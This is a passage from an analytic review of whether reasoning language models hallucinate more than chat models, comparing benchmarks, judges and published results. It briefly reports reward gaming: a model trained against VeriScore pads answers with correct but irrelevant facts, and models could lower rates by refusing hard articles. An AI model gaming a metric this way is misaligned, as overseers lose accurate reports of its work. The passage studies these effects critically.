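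That makes HHEM look too accurate, because its verdicts determined which articles were in the sample. The annotators also flagged 92% of the R1 summaries, so a judge that flagged every one would have agreed with them more often than HHEM did.

HHEM's result on V3 is worse than it looks. If the agreement rates are shares of 50, HHEM disagreed with the annotators on 6 R1 summaries and 15 V3 summaries. It had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, so these counts are possible only if it flagged 40 to 46 of R1's summaries and 4 to 10 of V3's. In that case, it caught at most 7 of the 19 V3 summaries that the annotators marked as hallucinated. V3's true hallucination rate on these articles was far higher than HHEM's verdicts suggest, although the articles may be unusually difficult.

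The plain language-model judge also did badly, and accepting benign additions is only part of the reason. If it had accepted all 33 benign cases and judged the other 17 R1 summaries correctly, it would have agreed with the annotators 34% of the time. It agreed only 14% of the time, so it must have missed at least 6 of the 13 non-benign hallucinations. The low hallucination rates that language-model judges give R1 therefore can't be read as the rate of harmful errors, even if one thinks benign additions shouldn't count.

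Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, ran a broader check on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the hallucinated summaries that the judge flags and the clean ones that it passes. Guessing at random gives 50%. The results below are for judging each summary as a whole:

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
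|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o with FACTS instructions | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini with FACTS instructions | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o beat HHEM on all four sets, which is hard to reconcile with Vectara's earlier advice. On FaithBench, HHEM was barely better than chance. FaithBench is a hard test for HHEM because it was built from 75 articles on which several automatic judges, including HHEM, disagreed most. Tamber and colleagues also excluded FaithBench's benign and questionable cases when scoring the judges, and HHEM had seemed strongest on the benign ones. HHEM has only 110 million parameters, yet it did better than some much larger language models.

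These results may not apply exactly to the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues write that it uses HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, but Vectara says on its leaderboard page that it uses the commercial version.

The paper proposes FaithJudge, which shows a language model other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on what is hallucinated in each, before it judges a new one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this reached 84.0% on FaithBench. It flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations, 40% of those whose worst fault was a benign addition, and 13% of the clean ones. So even with examples, the judge treated true additions inconsistently. The FaithBench annotators also often disagreed about which additions were benign.

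Tamber and colleagues also ranked ten models by the human labels and compared that ranking with the two automatic ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the annotators, and FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. A random ordering would differ on about 22. HHEM's higher count may be partly due to the articles, because the leaderboard ranks models on the full set, while FaithJudge used the same 75 difficult articles as the annotators.

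The choice of judge seems to affect the hallucination rates more than the ranking of the models, at least when the judges are all strong language models. When three of them graded the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one counted 31 hallucinated responses, another 52 and the third 71. Yet all three put Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in the top two places and Llama 4 Maverick third. There was also no clear sign of judges favouring themselves, since Gemini and o3-mini each ranked the other first.

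### Later models

By August 2025 the short-article leaderboard had many more reasoning models, and Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) had results for 46 models under the newer judge. FaithJudge covers summaries, answers to questions about supplied passages, and descriptions of local businesses written from structured data. Each pair gives the hallucination rate in percent with less reasoning and then with more:

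| Less reasoning → more reasoning | HHEM, short articles | FaithJudge, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 → DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.0 → 7.7 | no V3 result; R1 9.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal → high reasoning | 4.9 → 1.4 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 4.4 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off → on | | 18.6 → 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking off → on | | 19.6 → 14.1 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 1.5 → 6.8 | 15.9 → 17.8 |
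| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 3.0 → 16.1 (preview version) | 19.2 → 24.7 |

The gap between R1 and V3 had disappeared. Mendelevitch's prediction was only half right, because R1's rate had fallen by almost half while V3's had doubled. The new R1 was flagged no more often than the new V3, even though its summaries were much longer (139 words on average against 79) and so gave it more opportunities to add unsupported statements. On FaithJudge, R1-0528 came fourth of the 46 models, well ahead of GPT-4o. The 14.3% hallucination rate quoted for R1 applies to the version that DeepSeek replaced in May 2025.

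The GPT-5 and Claude rows are the most informative, because each compares a single model at two settings. More reasoning made no real difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4. It lowered GPT-5's rate by 3.5 points, about twice the margin of error, and Claude Opus 4's by 5.5 points, slightly more than its margin. It did not raise the rate by more than about a tenth of a point for any of the four models.

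The rows for o3 and QwQ show the opposite, but they compare different models. The results also depend on the task, which a single rate for "RAG tasks" hides. On the two summary sets in FaithJudge, QwQ hallucinated in 36% of its responses and Qwen2.5-32B in 21%. When the models described businesses from structured data, QwQ did slightly better, with 24% against 29%. Similarly, o3 at its medium setting was worse than GPT-4o at summaries (25% against 20%) and better at business descriptions (15% against 20%).

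Low rates on the short articles don't indicate general ability, either. Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 3.7% with its reasoning switched off, lower than o3, Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 at its minimal setting. Presumably a weak model is unlikely to add unsupported claims if it stays close to the wording of a short article.

Outside Vectara, HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* scored 37 models separately on avoiding factual errors and on staying faithful to instructions and context. It found reasoning models such as Qwen 3 and Claude 4 Opus in their thinking modes better at avoiding hallucinations, though GLM-Z1-Air, also a reasoning model, came 35th. It also found that models in general were better at faithfulness than at facts. The final score appears to be an average of the two parts, so a reasoning model could lead because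 it gets more facts right.

### Longer articles and a stricter prompt

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test because the best models all scored near zero. The new set has more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as an extract from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how the device starts up.

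The prompt is stricter too. It tells the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, and it limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. Under those rules "South Korean" and "cannabis" are plainly violations, so Vectara has settled the argument about true additions by counting them. A model that can't summarise a text may say so in a set sentence. Vectara now calculates each model's rate only from the articles it summarised, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. To guard against this, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised and includes a model in its top 25 chart only if that share is at least 95%.

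Several reasoning models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate in the top 25, at 3.3%, and versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had rates not much higher. With this many articles, the margin of error on a rate near 10% is about 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

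The change of test raised some models' rates much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 2.9% on the old, short articles and almost the same on the new ones. GPT-OSS-120B went from 2.4% to more than 10%. GPT-5 had scored between 1.4% and 4.9%, depending on its reasoning setting, and also rose to more than 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. The prompt and the way of handling refusals changed at the same time as the articles, so none of these increases shows that a model became worse.

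These results are the best evidence from summaries that leading reasoning models do worse than simpler ones, but Vectara's announcement doesn't compare any model with its own non-reasoning version. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but V3.2 is a later model that can also run with reasoning, and the announcement doesn't specify which mode was used. On the short articles, GPT-5's hallucination rate fell when it reasoned more. Testing it on the long articles at both reasoning settings would show whether that still holds.

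The announcement also includes no human check of HHEM's verdicts on the new articles. For R1 in early 2025, such a check showed that most of an apparent fourfold difference came from additions that readers would accept. The published rates don't show how much of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% comes from similar additions and how much from errors such as a wrong pin number in a chip manual.

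## False claims in long answers

In the last of the four kinds of test, a model gets a request such as "Tell me a bio of Julia Faye" and writes several paragraphs with no source text, so the tester has to find evidence to check its claims. One answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer is too crude. The usual score is factual precision, the share of checkable claims that evidence supports. Papers normally report 100% minus precision as the hallucination rate on these tests.

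### From paragraphs to a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the method on biographies in *FActScore*. A language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks another model whether the fact is true or false. The answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. When human annotators did the checking, at about $4 per biography, ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

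A claim can fail this check without being false. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Seven were missing from a Wikipedia page that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

The automatic judge's errors also depend on which system wrote the text. One version came within 1.5 points of the human score for both ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, but scored PerplexityAI almost 10 points too low. Another was nearly exact for PerplexityAI but scored the other two 5 to 7 points too high. Such errors could bias comparisons between reasoning models and chat models, since their writing styles may also differ.

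SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. A model extracts the claims, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone ("he" becomes a name), and drops any that are irrelevant. It then searches up to five times for each remaining claim before deciding whether the results support it. According to *FactAlign* (2024), testers who follow SAFE also ask for as many details and examples as possible. This presumably draws out riskier claims than an ordinary request would.

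*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracts too many claims, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. These extra claims change the percentage of claims counted as supported. The paper's own method, also called VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about events or states in the real world, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It searches Google once for each claim, and a model reads up to ten titles and snippets and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

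VeriScore's "unsupported" label combines claims that search results contradict with claims they neither support nor contradict. When people checked 320 claims against the same search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 for which the results were inconclusive. By these human labels, the search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims that VeriScore should mark as unsupported. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. A VeriScore "hallucination" is therefore often a claim that a quick search can't confirm, and the number of false claims is probably lower.

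### How much an answer ought to contain

Precision favors answers that say little, since a biography consisting of one correct date scores 100%. Min and colleagues found that two families of open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had nearly the same precision at the same size, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17.

The natural complement is recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what belongs in, say, a biography of Mary I of England. Min and colleagues give an example of such a biography that gets its facts right but says Mary was excluded from the succession without explaining how she was restored to it. A reader would notice this gap, but it wouldn't show up in a program's count of the claims.

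SAFE and VeriScore get round this by choosing a number of claims, $K$, that counts as enough. If $S$ claims are supported and $P$ is the precision, then

$$R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 80%, but it scores 89% with $K=20$ and 62% with $K=40$. Published results show a similar drop. *HalluLens* quotes LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with $K=64$ and 66.4 with $K=178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 with $K=64$.

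VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, so adding wordier models to the comparison can lower a model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a similar median. Song, Kim and Iyyer, who developed VeriScore, call it debatable whether longer answers are better.

### DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ on six sets of questions

The most thorough comparison of reasoning and chat models on long answers drops recall and reports the number of supported claims per answer instead, which it calls the detail level. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, who are mostly at Meta, tested R1 against V3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B against Qwen2.5-32B. They used VeriScore on six sets of questions, including LongFact, FActScore's biographies and two sets chosen to be hard (Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard). In each cell, the chat model's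 result comes first:

| Questions | V3 → R1: precision, % | V3 → R1: detail | Qwen → QwQ: precision, % | Qwen → QwQ: detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.0 → 65.3 | 43.1 → 42.1 | 73.6 → 56.7 | 33.8 → 42.8 |
| FAVA | 63.0 → 50.8 | 36.6 → 32.2 | 57.8 → 44.3 | 25.2 → 34.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 66.9 → 55.5 | 35.2 → 30.0 | 65.7 → 53.1 | 27.4 → 36.3 |
| Biography | 39.8 → 31.8 | 24.0 → 19.0 | 26.5 → 15.5 | 10.1 → 10.7 |
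| Factory-Hard | 22.3 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 8.0 | 22.6 → 13.9 | 8.9 → 8.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 30.5 | 62.2 → 46.1 | 26.1 → 31.5 |
| Average | 55.0 → 44.7 | 30.7 → 27.0 | 51.4 → 38.3 | 21.9 → 27.3 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. This result is much more consistent than those from the closed-book tests. For R1, it is also the opposite of the SimpleQA result, where R1 got more questions right than V3.

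Percentages don't show how many unsupported claims a reader has to deal with, but the averages allow an estimate. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and precision $P$, it has about $S(1-P)/P$ unsupported ones:

| Model | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.9 | 21 |
| QwQ-32B | 27.3 | 44 |

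The estimate is rough because it divides one average by another, which ignores how precision varies from answer to answer. Chen and colleagues give the real count for another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It made 22.1 unsupported claims per answer, while this formula gives 28.7. The numbers in the last column are therefore probably too high, perhaps by about a quarter. The ratios should be more reliable. When Chen and colleagues retrained the Llama model, its real count fell to 49% of the original, and the formula gives 47%.

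QwQ gives about a quarter more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B and about twice as many unsupported ones. Only around one in five of the additional claims has support. Someone collecting leads for an article, who will look up every statement, might accept that because QwQ includes five true claims that Qwen leaves out, but Qwen is much better for someone who will paste the answer into a briefing. On the penalised score, QwQ comes out ahead only if an unsupported claim does less than about a quarter as much harm as a supported one does good. How much harm unsupported claims do depends on how many of them are actually false.

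On Biography and Factory-Hard, the two sets that Qwen2.5-32B's knowledge covered least, even someone looking for leads gains nothing by using QwQ instead. QwQ made about as many supported claims, and its precision was 11 points lower on Biography and 9 points lower on Factory-Hard.

R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3 on every set and, by the same estimate, about a third more unsupported ones. Yet when GPT-4o compared whole answers for helpfulness, it chose R1's over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's over Qwen's 68% of the time. This suggests that the less accurate answers don't look worse, though human readers may judge them differently.

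Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, no humans checked these results. It is therefore unclear whether the reasoning models made more false claims or more claims that are hard to look up. A model that explains how one event led to another will produce more statements like the one about stuffed tigers. Such statements probably don't account for the whole gap on plain biographies, but a human check of even 200 claims from each model would have been worthwhile.

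### Rewarding a model for supported claims

Chen and colleagues suspect that R1 and QwQ do badly because their reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code. To see whether a different reward would help, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to reason before answering factual questions. They first fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers, each with a chain of thought, and then applied reinforcement learning. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward was

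$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot B,$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't. A response in the wrong format got −1. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

Suppose a short answer makes 9 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 40, of which 30 are supported. On the first term alone, the short answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.73. With $\lambda=\mu=0.1$ and a judge that prefers the long answer, the long one scores higher, about 1.17 to 1.13. The weights therefore determine how many mistakes the model can make in exchange for more detail.

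The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Rewarded for | Precision, % | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda=0.01$ | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
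| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone gave good results in every column of the table except the last. The model had learned to include true statements that were less relevant to the question, and adding a reward for detail made this worse while improving both factuality scores. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore cannot penalize correct facts for being irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also warn that a precision reward makes answers shorter and less detailed, though in this table the precision-only model gave more supported claims than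 the original.

Chen and colleagues' main model uses the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than that of the chat model it started from, with about a quarter more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones, so a model with a long chain of thought can be more factually precise than its starting model. Part of the gain may be adaptation to the test, because VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final score. A model could raise its precision by favouring the kind of encyclopedic statement that search snippets confirm. Chen and colleagues used different grading models for training and testing, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

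### OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appears to reach a more positive conclusion on a similar question. It reports that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with or without web access. OpenAI took the questions from FActScore and from LongFact's two groups, concepts and objects. It then used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer, check them in batches of ten with a web browser, and mark each as true, false or unsure.

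That compares one reasoning model with another. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in the card, also includes two chat models, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. These are the percentages of claims with errors when the models had no web access:

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
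| o4-mini (reasoning) | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| gpt-5-main (chat) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

In long answers, the older reasoning models had far higher error rates than the older chat model. o3's rate was four to seven times GPT-4o's, even though o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4o on SimpleQA in the same system card (46% against 52%). This is the clearest sign in OpenAI's own data that a short-question test can miss errors a model makes in long answers. GPT-5's reasoning version had about the same rate as GPT-4o on LongFact and a somewhat lower one on biographies, so much of its fivefold improvement over o3 only reversed o3's increase over GPT-4o.

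In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking's rates with web access ranged from 0.7% to 1.0%, and o3's from 4.5% to 5.7%. Web access helped o3 most on biographies. The chart includes no chat model.

OpenAI also graded answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web access. The figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

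| Model | Incorrect claims, % | Answers with a major error, % | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Here o3 and GPT-4o were level, and gpt-5-thinking beat gpt-5-main on all three counts. Gpt-5-thinking made more correct claims and a smaller share of incorrect ones, while QwQ and R1 did not do both against their counterparts. People agreed with this grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and thought the grader tended to be more accurate than the people. That is possible, but a review by someone other than the developer would be more convincing.

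OpenAI's error rates can't be compared with Meta's. VeriScore found 25% of V3's LongFact claims unsupported, while OpenAI's grader found errors in about 1% of GPT-4o's. The two chat models surely don't differ that much. OpenAI's grader can open web pages and has an "unsure" option, whereas VeriScore reads snippets and counts unsettled claims as unsupported.

A harder task can also change how the models rank. GPT-4o looked as good as GPT-5 on LongFact. But Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* quotes a *Nature* report in which a researcher named Asai found that GPT-5 without web access got 39% of its citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o.

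### Long conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around citations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming.

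The judge takes up to five claims from each answer and looks for the cited source, downloading full texts and PDFs where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support what the model wrote. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

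For programming, the judge looks at the whole answer and fails it for a single invented package, import or function. These are the average hallucination rates across the four subjects, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.8 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 60.0 | 30.2 |

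These rates are much higher than LongFact's, partly because the questions cover obscure material and partly because the rules are strict. A true statement fails if its citation gives the wrong year. The rates are best compared within each row, since the first two columns come from the same model with reasoning off and on.

Reasoning lowered the rate for both GPT models. For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement was on legal cases, where the rate fell from 46.4% to 33.5%, while on medical guidelines it rose slightly. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about a point better in each of the three subjects with citations and 7 points worse at programming. The programming difference could be chance, since there were 200 programming conversations. Nothing like R1's 10-point deficit in Meta's test appears here. This could be because V3.2 is a later model or because the judge is different.

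More reasoning didn't reliably lower the hallucination rate further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed answers create more risks of hallucination. They evaluate a fixed number of claims per answer, which makes precision more comparable across models but doesn't measure the total number of hallucinated claims. If a model writes three times as many claims at the same hallucination rate, it produces three times as many hallucinated claims, but its HalluHard score stays the same.

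Later turns were worse than earlier ones in the subjects with citations. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation, apparently because the model relies on its own earlier text as evidence. Single-question tests can't detect this.

Web search made a bigger difference than reasoning, mainly by reducing invented references. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share whose content the cited source didn't support fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6%, even with reasoning on. Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

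## Whether reasoning itself causes the difference

In HalluHard, turning reasoning on lowered the hallucination rate of both GPT models and barely changed DeepSeek-V3.2's. That fits poorly with the claim that reasoning makes models hallucinate more, which usually rests on three premises:

1. Reasoning models do worse than chat models on some test.
2. The test measures hallucination in the sense that matters.
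3. Reasoning produces the gap, and not something else that differs between the models.

The first premise is true of several tests, such as Meta's comparison of long answers. Whether the second is true depends on how hallucination is measured. Most of R1's extra hallucinations in Vectara's summaries were true or acceptable additions, so someone who cares only about false statements could reject the premise for that test and accept it for others. Someone who accepts both premises could still doubt the third.

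"Reasoning" in the third premise could mean writing a chain of thought before answering, or it could mean the training that teaches a model to do so. Four kinds of comparison bear on it, and they differ in how much they hold constant:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The average reasoning model and the average chat model | Only the test | Developer, size, age and all of the training |
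| A reasoning model and its counterpart | Sometimes the base model | Everything else in post-training |
| One model with reasoning on and off | The trained model | Prompts and settings that differ between the modes |
| One model with shorter and longer reasoning | The trained model and its mode | Limits that cut the reasoning off midway |

The last two are the cleanest, but they can't show the effects of training, because the model has the same training whether its reasoning is on or off. If learning to reason had made a model more likely to invent things in both modes, switching its reasoning off wouldn't reveal that.

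### Averages over 37 models

*Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a University of Hong Kong study, is the largest comparison of general-purpose and reasoning models. It tested 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two "unified" systems in Chinese. The factual part asked models for information and had them identify false facts and contradictory premises. The other part tested how faithful they were to instructions and supplied text. Higher scores are better in both.

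HKU Business School published every model's scores without labeling which were reasoning models, but most of the names make this clear. Under the most likely classification, reasoning models did somewhat better than general-purpose models on facts, averaging 48 against 42, and about the same on faithfulness, averaging 78 against 77. The difference on facts is small compared with the spread within each class, where scores range from 29 to 73 for reasoning models and from 19 to 64 for general-purpose models.

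Models from the same family give a different picture:

| Chat version → reasoning version | Factual score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
| Qwen 3 | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 52 | 80 → 68 |
| SenseChat V6 | 41 → 37 | 76 → 64 |
| Grok 3 | 36 → 29 | 84 → 76 |

Five of these six reasoning versions were less faithful than their chat versions, and none was more faithful. The class averages don't show this because some other developers' reasoning models did better than their chat models. For instance, OpenAI's o3 scored 100 on faithfulness, and GPT-4o scored 80. A class average therefore depends heavily on which developers' models it includes.

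R1 did slightly better than V3 on facts, as it had on SimpleQA, and worse on faithfulness, as it had in Vectara's summaries. But the faithfulness score also counts formatting errors and omitted requirements, which aren't hallucinations. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of 4, which suggests the test had 25 items. If so, R1's 12-point deficit is a difference of three items.

### A reasoning model and its counterpart

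Comparing a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart removes differences between developers but not differences in post-training, and Yao and colleagues found that accuracy rose or fell depending on the training recipe. In Vectara's experiment, V3 wrote few unsupported summaries even when it worked from R1's reasoning, which suggests that R1's chain of thought wasn't enough to cause the unsupported additions in R1's own summaries.

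Li and Ng make the most direct case that reinforcement learning is to blame, and they back it with a theoretical analysis. Suppose a model answers a training question correctly with probability $p$ and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Most attempts at a hard question then teach it nothing, and the rare success produces a large update. The standard deviation of the updates, relative to their mean, is

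$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in a hundred. Li and Ng argue that this makes training unstable. They add that the model has to keep its answers varied in order to stumble on the right one, which raises the risk of hallucination. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of zero every time, so nothing pushes it towards a better one.

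This theory explains well how training can fail to correct a mistake, but it explains less well why R1 gets questions wrong that V3 gets right, which is the gap Li and Ng set out to explain. It would have to show how training on mathematics and code turns right answers about other subjects into wrong ones, but the argument about confident errors starts from a model that is already wrong. Four of the six pairs in their main chart also involve distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, so unstable rewards can't directly explain those models' large drops.

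Changing the reward or the training problems can also change the result. Meta's small Llama model became more precise when its reasoning training rewarded supported claims. Song and colleagues added some unanswerable problems to the training, and most of their models learned to refuse them. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to make it hallucinate more, though some common training methods may.

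### Switching reasoning on and off

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compares six models with and without reasoning on 800 SimpleQA questions. The figures are percentages of all questions, with the result without reasoning before the arrow. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
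|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |

Four models made fewer false statements with reasoning, and two made more. With reasoning, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it does better whatever the penalty for errors. The two Qwen models declined to answer more often but were no more accurate.

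Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered about 29 more questions per hundred with reasoning and got about a third of those right. The share of its attempted answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 70% to 68%, but it gave far more false answers in total, so reasoning did raise this model's overall error rate on this test. The Claude result is harder to interpret because in reasoning mode the model was also prompted to use up all its thinking tokens.

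Zhao and colleagues also used FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that mostly require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. With reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on these questions rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, but its overall error rate also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%. Without reasoning, it declined three quarters of the questions, so few people would prefer that version despite its lower error rate.

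Totals like these can hide changes in both directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, followed individual TriviaQA questions through both modes of five Qwen3 models:

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain, points |
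|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 |

Wang and colleagues call the cases in the third column "thinking-induced hallucination". The chains of thought in these cases often contain phrases such as "But wait" as the model abandons a correct answer. Reasoning can clearly cause such errors, but it corrected more answers than it made wrong at every model size. Some of the errors are probably due to chance, since a model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its answer between two runs in the same mode.

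Wang and colleagues try to remedy this by training on groups that mix answers given with and without reasoning. In ordinary group training, if every reasoned answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the group also includes a correct direct answer, the reasoned answers get a negative advantage. They report that this made two of the Qwen3 models more reliable on six sets of factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

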